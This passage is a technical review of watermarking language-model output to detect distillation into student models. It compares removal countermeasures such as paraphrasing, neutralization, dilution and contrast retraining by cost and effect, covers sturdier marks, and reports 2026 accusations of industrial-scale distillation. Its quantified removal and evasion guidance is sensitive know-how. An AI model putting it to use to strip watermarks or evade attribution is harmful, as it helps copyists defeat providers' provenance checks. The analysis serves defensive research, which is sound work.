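| KGW, N = 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.25 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.18 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.26 |
| KGW, N = 2 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.50 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
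| SynthID-Text, N = 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| SynthID-Text, N = 3 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The method worked best on KGW. With SynthID-Text at N = 2, the new Llama student had a p-value of 0.008 on web text, no better than the 0.006 of a student trained only on DIPPER's paraphrases. With Unigram, the new Qwen student kept about 70% of the z-score, and the provider could detect the watermark in a single reply.

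Both failures occurred where DIPPER had removed little of the trace. Judging by the z-scores, which are only a rough measure of the bias, the weak student kept 79% of the trace for SynthID-Text at N = 2 in Llama, and 78% for Unigram in Qwen. The contrast would need a β of about 3.5 or more to cancel what remained. For KGW at N = 1 in Llama, the weak student kept only 39%, so a β of about 0.6 would be enough. A stronger paraphraser might therefore fix the failures, but it would also make more errors, which the contrast would exaggerate.

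The published comparisons do not show how much the contrast itself contributed. The new student is a second-generation student, so it should inherit less of the watermark even without any correction. To separate the two effects, Yi and colleagues would have to compare it with a student trained on the weak student's ordinary text, but their tables do not include that comparison.

Because the outputs were short, the removal may also look more complete than it is. For KGW at N = 1, the new students' p-values were between 0.18 and 0.29 in all four tests, two with each model, while the untrained models' were between 0.54 and 0.62. This consistent gap suggests that a weak trace of the watermark remained. A p-value of 0.25 for at most 512 tokens corresponds to an excess of at least 1.5 percentage points of green tokens. With that excess, the provider could reach a z-score of 4 by pooling about 37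 outputs, or fewer than 19,000 tokens. A block of 30,000 tokens, the size Pan and colleagues tested at n = 2, would have given a z-score of about 5.

These tests also used only text that the students wrote. The method's advantage over neutralization is that it changes the weights, so the most informative test would be to run reading mode on the new student with the teacher's original answers.

### What the new student keeps

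On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, the new Llama students scored 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points below the marked ones. The differences look small because the marked students had gained little from distillation. Averaged over the six watermark settings, the new Llama students kept 59% of that gain, about the same as students trained on paraphrases alone. The Qwen students kept 58%.

The loss on TruthfulQA was larger in one setting, KGW at N = 1, where the Llama student's score fell by 6.9 points, from 45.3% to 38.4%, less than a point above its score before any training. In the other five settings, the score fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points. On average, the Llama students kept 48% of their gain, again about the same as with paraphrasing alone. SynthID-Text at N = 2 was the worst case overall, because the Llama student lost about 90% of its gain on ARC and nearly all of it on TruthfulQA, yet still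 showed signs of the watermark.

Neither test requires the student to write, and there are signs that its writing got worse. In one published example, the models are asked why chicken releases so much liquid in a pan. The watermarked student gives a formatted list with some wrong explanations. The new student gives a better explanation, but in one long sentence without punctuation. The contrast may have removed the formatting learned from the teacher along with the watermark.

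Yi and colleagues measure perplexity, which is lower when another model can predict the text more easily. Text from their method scored between 1.6 and 2.2, compared with 18 to 42 for watermarked text in which they had randomly changed 10% of the tokens. They take this as evidence of quality, but random edits make any text hard to predict, and Gu and colleagues point out that repetitive text also has low perplexity. At a perplexity of 1.8, the scoring model gives each token in the text a probability of about 55% on average, which is high for free-form writing.

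### Classifiers as detectors of scrubbed students

A provider might still recognise a student after the usual test has stopped working. Yi and colleagues ran their trained watermark classifiers on text from the new students and report accuracies of 66% for Unigram; 60%, 54% and 22% for KGW at N = 1, 2 and 3; and 62% and 52% for SynthID-Text at N = 2 and 3. They conclude that classifiers are more robust than p-values, especially for SynthID-Text, and write that accuracy stays at 80% for that watermark, although their table does not support that figure.

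The accuracies are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. A score of 22% would be far worse than guessing if half of the test texts were unmarked, so probably all the texts came from scrubbed students and the score is the share that the classifier flagged. A score of 62% could then be strong evidence if the classifier flags 4% of unrelated text, but almost none if it flags 60%. For SynthID-Text at N = 2, the best classifiers were right about 96% to 98% of the time on the teacher's text, so their false-alarm rate there was probably low. Text from a small student model may differ enough from the teacher's to change that rate.

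Even a reliable classifier may be recognising the teacher's stylistic habits, many of which the student keeps after the watermark is removed. It could then flag a student of that teacher whether or not the training text was watermarked. That is useful to a provider, which cares more about the copying than the watermark. But a model can also pick up these habits from chatbot answers on the web, or from another model that trained on the same data as the teacher.

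The provider can control for style by training the classifier on teacher text watermarked with the real key and with decoy keys, using the same prompts and settings. Any difference the classifier finds must then come from the key. Such a classifier would probably add little, because a provider that holds the key can count green tokens directly.

The ordinary test also has a firmer basis for its p-values. The provider chose the key at random, so an unconnected model can favour green tokens only by chance. A classifier has no such guarantee, so the provider has to estimate its false-alarm rate from other models. These should resemble the suspect in size, age and training, and the provider must be confident that none of them learned from the teacher. For a p-value of 0.001, the suspect would have to outscore 999 such models.

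## Marks designed to survive removal

Paraphrasing and neutralization work because KGW, SynthID-Text and similar watermarks mark the choice of individual tokens, and a distiller can change many of those choices without changing an answer's meaning. Researchers have proposed several watermarks that should be harder to remove or easier to detect. Some still use token choices but leave a stronger trace in the student or come with a more sensitive test. Others use the meaning of sentences, habits such as closing with a question, or the scores a student receives during training.

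### Picking tokens for their effect on a student

KGW adds the same δ to the logit of every green token, however unlikely the token is. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) keeps the key and the green lists but gives the largest bonus to the tokens that would most increase a student model's bias toward green tokens.

The provider doesn't know which model the distiller will train, so it runs a small model of its own, called the proxy, next to the teacher. Ideally, the bonus for a token would reflect how much the proxy's preference for green tokens would grow if the proxy trained on that token. An exact answer would take a separate gradient calculation for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a training step that raises one token's logit leaves the others unchanged, which gives a simple formula:

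bonus = λ × q × (g − L)

Here q is the proxy's probability for the token, g is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, L is the proxy's total probability for green tokens, and λ sets the strength. Likely green tokens gain the most, likely red tokens lose the most, and unlikely tokens hardly change.

If the teacher and the proxy give two words equal probability and only one is green, then with λ = 64, one of the settings in the paper, the green word gains 16 and the red word loses 16. The teacher then practically always writes the green word. KGW with δ = 5 has nearly the same effect, at 99%. If a red word instead has a probability of 99% and a green word 1%, KGW would make the teacher write the green word 60% of the time, while the proxy-based bonus would raise its probability only to about 3.5%. The fingerprint therefore comes mostly from places where more than one word has a substantial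 probability.

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 7,473 school mathematics problems with n = 3 and γ = 0.5. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was either the same model or Llama-3.2-3B. At equal teacher accuracy, the new method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. Xu and colleagues also compared 100 fingerprinted students with 100 clean ones, using only text sampled from the Llama student. At a threshold that flagged none of the clean students, the test flagged 55% of the fingerprinted ones, compared with 24% for ordinary green lists.

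The gain is smaller than the drop in p-value makes it look. The paper uses a cautious formula, p = exp(−2T × excess²), where T is the number of scored tokens. If both tests scored equally many tokens, a drop from 0.09 to 0.01 means the excess was about 1.4 times as large, so the provider would need about half as much text. A distiller could cancel that advantage by using unmarked text for a little over a quarter of its training data. DIPPER, which left roughly a fifth of KGW's trace in one of Pan and colleagues' students, would much more than cancel it.

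Fingerprints this strong also reduce the teacher's accuracy. It solved about 67% of the problems in the comparison of 200 students, compared with about 80% at λ = 64. Xu and colleagues suggest that a provider fingerprint only its responses to requests it suspects of feeding a distiller, which would leave part of the training data unmarked. In their tests of such mixtures, both methods weakened as the marked share fell. The new method still did better except at low shares, where neither left much of a trace. It also did better when the student was trained with full fine-tuning or Q-LoRA.

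They did not test paraphrasing or filtering. The fingerprint still depends on three-token windows, so paraphrasing should break it as it breaks KGW. Estimating the rule from the student might be harder, because the bonus for a token changes with the context as well as the prefix.

### TextSeal and the search for faint traces

TextSeal, from Sander and colleagues, builds on Gumbel-max. With a single key, Gumbel-max always produces the same answer to the same prompt, and a repeated phrase can trap the model in a loop. TextSeal therefore uses two keys and picks one at random for each token, choosing the main key 90% of the time by default. The detector has no record of which key produced a token, so it calculates −ln(1 − r) under each key, where r is the token's secret random number, and adds the two values with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, and marked text scores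 higher.

The detector also gives more weight to tokens where a small helper model assigns meaningful probability to several continuations. In a reading-mode test of a student, this weighting lowered the p-value from 2 × 10⁻⁸⁴ to 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The z-score rises about as much as it would with 30% more text, so the weighting partly offsets any countermeasure that only weakens the trace.

TextSeal's most distinctive feature is its ability to detect a marked passage within a mostly unmarked document. The detector scores overlapping windows of 50, 100, 200 and more tokens, picks the strongest, and corrects the p-value for the number of windows it tried. It found a 400-token marked passage in a 12,000-token document with a p-value below 10⁻⁴, whereas a test on the whole text stopped working when documents reached about 4,000 tokens. In an 8,000-token document, the detector succeeded when the researchers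 split the passage into three pieces, but failed when they split it into five.

This would help a provider that obtained a distiller's training set find its own text in it. It would probably do little for a test on the student model, because the student's bias is spread thinly through everything it writes and no window of text stands out.

The students in the distillation experiment trained on the teacher's exact wording, so their strong traces do not show how much of the mark would remain after paraphrasing. The mark probably would not survive much paraphrasing, since Chang and colleagues found that moderate rewriting defeated both tests on the student's text at a similar window size.

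TextSeal has clearer advantages in everyday use. It adds at most 0.3% to the teacher's time per token, compared with up to 1.1% for SynthID-Text. People who compared 6,000 pairs of marked and unmarked answers in five languages showed no overall preference.

### Marks in the meaning of sentences

A semantic watermark relies on an encoder, an extra model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. SemStamp, which Hou and colleagues published in 2023, divides the space of possible meanings into regions. The meaning of each sentence determines which regions the next sentence may fall in, and the teacher generates candidates until one falls in an allowed region. A paraphrase usually stays in the same region, so the mark should survive rewording. It is more vulnerable to paraphrasing that merges or reorders sentences.

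The repeated attempts make the teacher slow. If a quarter of the regions are allowed, it needs four attempts per sentence on average and must run the encoder after each. It also can't show the user any part of a sentence until the whole sentence has passed. Other semantic schemes avoid the retries by adjusting the token scores directly, but they still need the encoder. Sander and colleagues accept that semantic watermarks resist attackers better, but leave them out of their comparison because the encoder makes them harder to deploy.

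It is unknown whether a student would inherit such a mark. None of the inheritance experiments by Gu, Sander, Pan or Yi and their colleagues included one. With only a few regions, the student would see many examples of each rule, which should help. But it would have to learn an arbitrary link between the meaning of one sentence and the meaning of the next, which may be much harder than learning which word tends to follow "the".

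Even if the student inherited the mark, the provider would get only one piece of evidence per sentence. Suppose 30% of the student's sentences fall in allowed regions, where 25% is normal. The provider would need about 1,200 sentences, or 24,000 tokens at 20 tokens per sentence, to reach a z-score of 4. With the same excess in a token-level mark, the provider would need only about 1,200 tokens.

### Habits that a student picks up

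A provider can also mark its answers through the teacher's behaviour. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a hidden instruction to end each answer with a question about the user's purpose or technical set-up. A sparser version added the question for only about a fifth of the prompts. Another version used the same prompts but replaced the question with a sentence of conditional advice, such as one beginning "In practice, this works best when".

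The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Small students from three model families trained on its answers to 3,009 prompts, then answered 561 new prompts without any hidden instruction. A separate language model judged whether each reply showed the habit, and the table gives the percentage that did. The teacher's figure for conditional advice is an estimate from its rates on the selected prompts and on the rest.

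| Habit | Teacher | Gemma-3-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question after every answer | 91 | 81 | 74 | 41 |
| Question after about a fifth | 18 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Conditional advice in about a fifth | 17 | 12 | 7 | 7 |

Students of the unmarked teacher showed these habits in less than 2% of their replies, so a provider would need few queries to detect a student of the marked one. For example, if a student asks such a question in 8 of 50 replies and the normal rate is 1.7%, the p-value is about 2 in a million.

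The weak point in that calculation is the normal rate, which the provider has to estimate from comparable models, as it would for a classifier. Many chatbots ask follow-up questions, and a student could learn to do so from any of them, so the habit alone would not identify the teacher.

Yang and colleagues tested paraphrasing by having DIPPER reword the users' prompts and then asking the teacher again. The teacher followed its hidden instruction less often, and its rate of closing questions fell from 90.9% to 60.4%. In students trained on these answers, the rate fell from 81% to 48% for Gemma and, judging by the published ratios, to about 55% for OLMo and 18% for Qwen. The students received the teacher's answers unaltered, whereas a distiller would normally paraphrase them.

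The researchers say that rewriting the answers and attacks aimed at the habit are both untested. They expect that a simple text filter, or an instruction to the student model, would remove the closing question. They think conditional advice would be harder to remove because it is part of the answer's content. An ordinary paraphraser meant to preserve content might well keep both the question and the advice.

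A distiller can only target a habit it notices. In a pilot with two Qwen models, 99.6% of the marked student's replies ended in a question mark, compared with 5.1% of the unmarked student's, and a distiller could find a difference that large by counting. The sparser habit is less obvious. In a study with 20 people, mostly from the researchers' own laboratory, average satisfaction with marked conversations was within 0.2 points of satisfaction with unmarked ones on a five-point scale. But people who are satisfied with a conversation may still have noticed the questions, and a distiller can compare thousands of answers side by side.

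### Marks in reward scores

A distiller can train a student on a strong model's scores instead of its text. The student writes several answers to each problem, the strong model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers that score well. The student then has no text watermark to inherit, and the distiller has no provider text to paraphrase. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li and colleagues hide the mark in the scores.

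The provider picks four habits, each with two alternatives of similar quality, and secretly registers one as preferred. For the smaller students, the habits were stylistic, such as using double or single quotation marks in code and starting a solution's last paragraph with "Therefore" or "So". For the largest student, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they were ways of solving a problem, such as proving a geometric result with or without coordinates.

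Each problem tests one habit. If an answer deserves at least 60 points out of 100, the scoring model adds 5 points if it uses the preferred alternative and subtracts 5 if it uses the other. Two equally good proofs that would both have scored 80 get 85 and 75. Training compares 16 answers to the same problem, so a small difference matters when their quality is similar. An answer that is more than 10 points better than another still ranks higher, whichever alternative it uses.

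Across nine combinations of student and scoring model, marked training made the preferred alternatives 7.6 to 15.4 percentage points more common among the student's correct answers than unmarked training did, without hurting task performance. To detect the mark, the provider compares a suspect model with 100 unmarked models, half of which were trained on scores that favoured decoy habits. All eight marked students scored higher than every model in their comparison group, giving each a p-value of 1/101. None of 40 models from other families crossed the threshold.

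The researchers then tried to train the mark out of the largest student, where it had started at 15.4 points.

| Further training | Steps | Remaining effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat data | 1,024 | 15.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with unmarked scores | 1,024 | 18.7 |
| Fine-tuning balanced across the four habits | 2,048 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning against the registered preferences | 2,048 | 1.8 |

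Habits in how a model presents its answers were less durable than habits in how it solves problems. Llama-3-8B had learned a single habit for ending its mathematical solutions. Further training on ordinary chat data reduced the effect by about a tenth, from 43.6 to 39.2 points on one test and from 64.9 to 58.4 on another.

The paper does not report whether the provider's test would still work after the targeted training. The weakest marked student had a test score of 6.6, and the threshold for the largest model was 1.5. If the score shrinks in proportion to the effect, it would fall to about 3.1 after balanced fine-tuning, which is still detectable, and to about 0.8 after reinforcement learning against the mark, which is below the threshold.

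Both targeted methods require the distiller to know which habits the provider chose, and the more effective one also requires knowing which alternatives the provider preferred. A distiller could look for these habits by comparing the student before and after training, as Pan and colleagues do with tokens. Li and colleagues list 32 candidate habits for code alone, and a program could count how often many of them occur. Problem-solving strategies are harder to list, and reinforcement learning may change them for reasons unrelated to the mark. The distiller would also need an unmarked scoring model to preserve the student's abilities, and a distiller with a good enough scoring model has less need for the provider's model.

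Averaging the provider's scores with those of an unmarked model would be simpler, but probably not very effective. It would halve the shift from 5 points to 2.5, and the researchers still found an effect of 11.5 percentage points when they trained with a 2.5-point shift.

### Fewer choices, and more visible ones

A mark survives rewording if it is in a feature that rewording preserves, but an answer has few such features. A 200-token answer has up to 200 token choices but only about ten sentences and one ending. Four habits with two alternatives each allow only 16 codes. Li and colleagues require the codes of different providers to differ in at least two places, so at most eight providers could share the same four habits. Adding habits is difficult because both alternatives must occur naturally on the same problems and be about equally good.

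Habits are also harder to keep secret than KGW's rule. A distiller needs a large amount of text to estimate the rule, but a habit can be described in one sentence, and once that description leaks, every distiller knows what to remove. The provider can choose a new habit for future answers, but it can't change the answers it has already sold.

Yang and colleagues suggest using habits, such as ending answers with a question, alongside token-level watermarks because the two have different weaknesses. A distiller who paraphrases every answer could weaken the watermark but still pass on the closing questions. Deleting those questions leaves the watermark in the rest of the text. Yang and colleagues did not test the combination.

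### When removal ruins the data

A distiller has much less room to change protein structures harmlessly. *MARCO* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) marks the output of models that generate three-dimensional protein structures step by step from random noise. It shifts the structure slightly at each step so that a decoder can later read a 64-bit message from its shape. Models trained on marked structures inherited the mark, and the decoder recovered at least 90% of the bits from their output.

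The researchers tried to erase the mark by letting simulated physical forces pull each structure towards a lower-energy shape. With weak restraints, the mark faded, but the structures became so distorted that a model trained on them was useless. The researchers also added noise while training the copied model. Moderate noise left the mark intact, and noise strong enough to weaken the mark ruined the model.

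Dilution avoids this damage because it leaves every structure unchanged. When only 10% of the training structures were marked, the share of the copied model's outputs that tested positive fell from 100% to 68%. The false-alarm rate was far lower, about one in a thousand, so Chen and colleagues' test could still identify the copied model from a handful of its structures.

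## What each countermeasure costs and how much detectability it removes

The extra text that a countermeasure forces the provider to collect is a common measure of how well different methods work. If a countermeasure lowers the z-score at a given text length, the provider has to lengthen its test by this factor to reach its old level of significance:

factor = (z before / z after)²

### The factor for each method

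Pan and colleagues do not publish such a factor, but it can be calculated from their p-values. In 10,000 tokens from Llama-7b with KGW at n = 2, the untouched student had a z-score of 10.9. Untargeted paraphrasing lowered it to 2.9 and neutralization to 1.3, which gives factors of about 15 and 70.

Targeted paraphrasing left no measurable signal, so the data give only a lower limit for its factor. The longest test at this window size used 30,000 tokens and gave a z-score of −0.7. If 5% of the original trace had remained, the expected score would have been about 1, and a score of −0.7 or lower would still have occurred by chance about one time in 20. The result is therefore consistent with any factor above roughly 350.

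The factor of 70 for neutralization is less certain than the factor of 15 for paraphrasing because it depends on a small z-score. If the 30,000-token scores came from single blocks, each would vary by about 1 by chance. The true factor could then be anywhere from 35 to 230 for neutralization and from 9 to 20 for paraphrasing.

In the same experiments, paraphrasing had a factor of 13 to 30 wherever a clear trace remained, and neutralization had a factor of 40 to 90 where it left a noticeable excess. Neutralization did much worse in later tests by Yi and colleagues, with a factor below 5 in four of six cases.

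The table compares the main countermeasures on this scale. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. For paraphrasing and neutralization, quality is the share of Llama-7b's MTBench gain that the student kept with KGW at n = 2. The other rows come from different students or from calculations, so small differences between factors mean little.

| Countermeasure | What the distiller needs | Preparation | Running cost | Quality kept | Factor | Works if the weights are public |
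|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering a half-marked pool of 200-token samples | A detector | One scan of the data | None | Nearly all clean samples stay | 13 | Yes |
| Diluting to 10% marked text | Nine times as much similar unmarked text | Collecting that text | None | Depends on the added text | 100 | Partly |
| Mixing ten teachers | Ten comparable models | Querying all ten | None | Stable when the teachers are equally good | 100 for each provider, 10 if they pool results | Partly |
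| Untargeted paraphrasing | A paraphraser | 254 GPU-hours | None | 56% | 15 | Partly |
| Targeted paraphrasing | A paraphraser and an estimate of the rule | 297 GPU-hours | None | 22% | No measurable signal | Untested |
| Neutralization | An estimate of the rule | 29 GPU-hours | 0.0068 seconds per token | All | 70 | No |
| Further training on web text | Unmarked text | 2,500 training steps | None | Unmeasured | 20 | Partly |
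| Retraining on contrasted text | A paraphraser | Rewriting, new text and three training runs | None | 59% of the gain on ARC | 50–90 | Untested |

"Partly" means that a provider with the weights could still find some of the trace, especially if it has the original answers.

Dilution can remove as much detectability as the more elaborate methods. A distiller could match paraphrasing's factor of 15 by limiting marked text to 26% of its training data, and neutralization's factor of 70 by limiting it to 12%. Whether dilution is cheaper depends on the price of unmarked text of similar quality.

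When two countermeasures act independently, their factors should multiply. Diluting the data until only half is marked, then paraphrasing that half, would give 4 × 15, or 60. Paraphrasing and neutralization together may give less than the product of their factors, because the distiller estimates the rule from the change in the student's behaviour, which paraphrasing makes fainter.

### Computing time and money

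Pan and colleagues measured preparation times for their 200,000 short answers on eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. Untargeted paraphrasing took 31.8 hours, targeted paraphrasing 37.1 hours and neutralization 3.6 hours. Paraphrasing is slow because the paraphraser generates one token at a time. Neutralization is faster because the two versions of the student used to estimate the watermark's rule can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once.

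At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the three methods would cost about $760, $890 and $90. Real campaigns are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges by three Chinese companies. Paraphrasing that many answers of the same length would take about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost about $61,000.

This estimate could be far too high or far too low. Pan and colleagues' answers had at most about 130 tokens. If the real exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, the bill would exceed $900,000. But each GPU in the experiment generated fewer than 30 tokens per second. Software that processes many texts at once typically generates over a thousand per second with a model of similar size, so an efficient distiller would pay far less. For a company that trains large models, the quality lost by paraphrasing probably matters more than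 the computing bill.

Neutralization needs little preparation but slows every reply by 0.0068 seconds per token, which Pan and colleagues call a slight delay. A student that normally writes 50 tokens per second would drop to 37, and one that writes 150 would drop to 74. A 500-token reply would take 3.4 seconds longer. The subtraction itself takes far less time on a GPU, so most of the delay probably comes from fetching the stored scores, and better software could shorten it.

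The delay also adds up over the life of a service. Neutralization takes about 225 fewer GPU-hours to prepare than untargeted paraphrasing. On a GPU that generates one reply at a time, the delay would cancel out this saving after about 120 million tokens. If the GPU generates 100 replies at once and the delay holds them all up together, it would take about 12 billion tokens.

### Real distillation campaigns

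In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three had responded publicly by publication.

The campaigns in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) were larger still. The last column of the table applies Pan and colleagues' paraphrasing speed to each campaign. It assumes that the distiller rewrites every exchange and that the exchanges are as short as Pan and colleagues'.

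| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | GPU-hours to paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 192,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 29,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 15,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 4,300 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 500 |

Even for Alibaba, the computing would cost under $600,000 at the assumed price. Anthropic's estimate of the size of Alibaba's campaign had grown quickly. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had earlier counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

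OpenAI made similar accusations in a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In written testimony to the same committee, Yusuf Mahmood quotes the memo's claim that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, use "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for distillation. In other passages, quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI says that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect model outputs and hid the source of their requests behind third-party routers. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

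In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and states that they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The entry for DeepSeek lists 12 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If each of these four companies had watermarked its text and supplied an equal share of the data, the mixture alone would have made each company's watermark harder to detect by a factor of 16, about the same effect as paraphrasing.

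However, the DeepSeek entry includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, even though it covers distillation up to mid-2025.

### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and said distillation is a common and neutral technique that US companies also use. The spokesperson also accused Washington of double standards, threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese firms, and said some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) adds that the ministry objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary commercial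 activity.

Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's AI progress to its own technological strength, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The six companies did not respond to requests for comment, The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026) reports.

The commerce ministry defends distillation as a normal practice, but that does not settle whether these companies used fraudulent accounts. In its reply, as Xinhua reports it, the ministry does not address the figures for individual companies. Anthropic describes its evidence but does not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its attributions.

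### No public case of watermark removal

None of these accounts describes a distiller removing a watermark. In the closest case, Anthropic says that Zhipu sent captured reasoning traces back through Claude to clean them for training, and that 770,609 exchanges went through this step in ten days. Xiaomi also used Claude to turn long conversations into cleaner training examples.

Such cleaning resembles untargeted paraphrasing, but it was evidently meant to improve the training data. It would also be a poor way to remove Claude's watermark, because a Claude model that watermarks its output would also watermark the traces it rewrites.

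In the advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI report that distillers use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures", but the summary does not specify which countermeasures. The agencies advise providers who suspect distillation to subtly alter their answers to make them less useful for training. A quality check could catch these alterations, but it would probably miss a text watermark, which has little effect on answer quality.

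Distillers may have had little reason so far to remove a watermark from Claude's text. Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, after all the periods in the table above, so these campaigns probably collected mostly unmarked answers. Providers usually see little of what distillers do with the text they collect, but Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. A distiller that asked Claude for help removing a watermark could reveal its plan in the same way.

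### What the test costs the provider

At n = 2, the factors in the table add little to the provider's cost or time. If each reply has 150 tokens, the provider needs about 10 replies to detect the watermark in the untouched Llama-7b, about 140 after untargeted paraphrasing and about 650 after neutralization. Assuming a price of $10 per million tokens and a limit of 60 requests per minute, 650 replies would cost about a dollar and take 11 minutes to collect.

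The same factors matter much more at n = 3, where the provider already needs about 160,000 tokens to test the untouched student. A factor of 15 would raise this to 2.4 million tokens, or 16,000 replies, and a factor of 70 to about 11 million tokens, or 75,000 replies. The provider could still afford the queries, but the usual token test worked best for Chang and colleagues at about 500,000 tokens, far fewer than either amount.

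A long series of similar prompts may also alert the suspect. Anthropic recognises distillers by large volumes of repetitive requests from coordinated accounts, and a suspect could recognise a provider's test by the same signs. The suspect could then block the provider or send the provider's requests to a different model.

A provider that has the student's weights avoids these problems because it can run the student on its own computers, without rate limits or neutralization. Some of the models in the dispute have public weights. For example, Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3, which The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes as the most cyber-capable open-weights model in a US government assessment. If the distiller keeps the weights private, the provider would need the distiller's cooperation or a legal order to get them.

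Testing a student model through a service also risks mistaking the teacher's output for the student's. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own, and that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. A provider testing such a service would partly be scoring its own model's text.

Even a small share of forwarded requests could look like an inherited watermark. In one of Sander and colleagues' experiments at n = 2, the teacher's text had an excess of about 25 percentage points and the student's about 3.5. If an unmarked model's service forwarded 5% of its requests to such a teacher, the average excess would be about 1.25 points, about a third of the student's. The provider can tell the two apart by scoring each reply separately. A forwarded reply of 200 tokens would typically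 have a z-score of 7 or more, compared with about 1 for a reply from the student.

### Evidence from account records

Removing a watermark does not erase the records a distiller leaves while collecting the text. Anthropic attributed the campaigns in its February account using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers through their metadata. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

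Records can also reveal a distillation campaign before there is a student model to test. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Account records show who collected the answers, but not whether a particular student model trained on them. An inherited watermark can show that it did, so a provider with both has a much stronger case.

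The provider's records are weakest as evidence when the distiller buys its data. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had got them from intermediary services that logged their users' exchanges. MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. In such cases, the records lead to the reseller or its customers. An inherited watermark may then be the provider's best evidence against the company that trained the student, which gives that company the most reason to remove it.

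Providers can also stop distillers from collecting the text. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens from Claude than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours, and had begun charging for certain blocked requests.

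These defences also have drawbacks. Anthropic said it had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic, that some developers had to update their software, and that its filters could block up to 0.1% of legitimate requests. It expected distillers to keep adapting, but had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new measures.

Blocking also makes the remaining copying harder to detect through a watermark, because a distiller that replaces the blocked text with similar unmarked text dilutes the mark. Cutting marked text tenfold makes detection harder by a factor of 100, and cutting it a hundredfold makes detection harder by a factor of 10,000.
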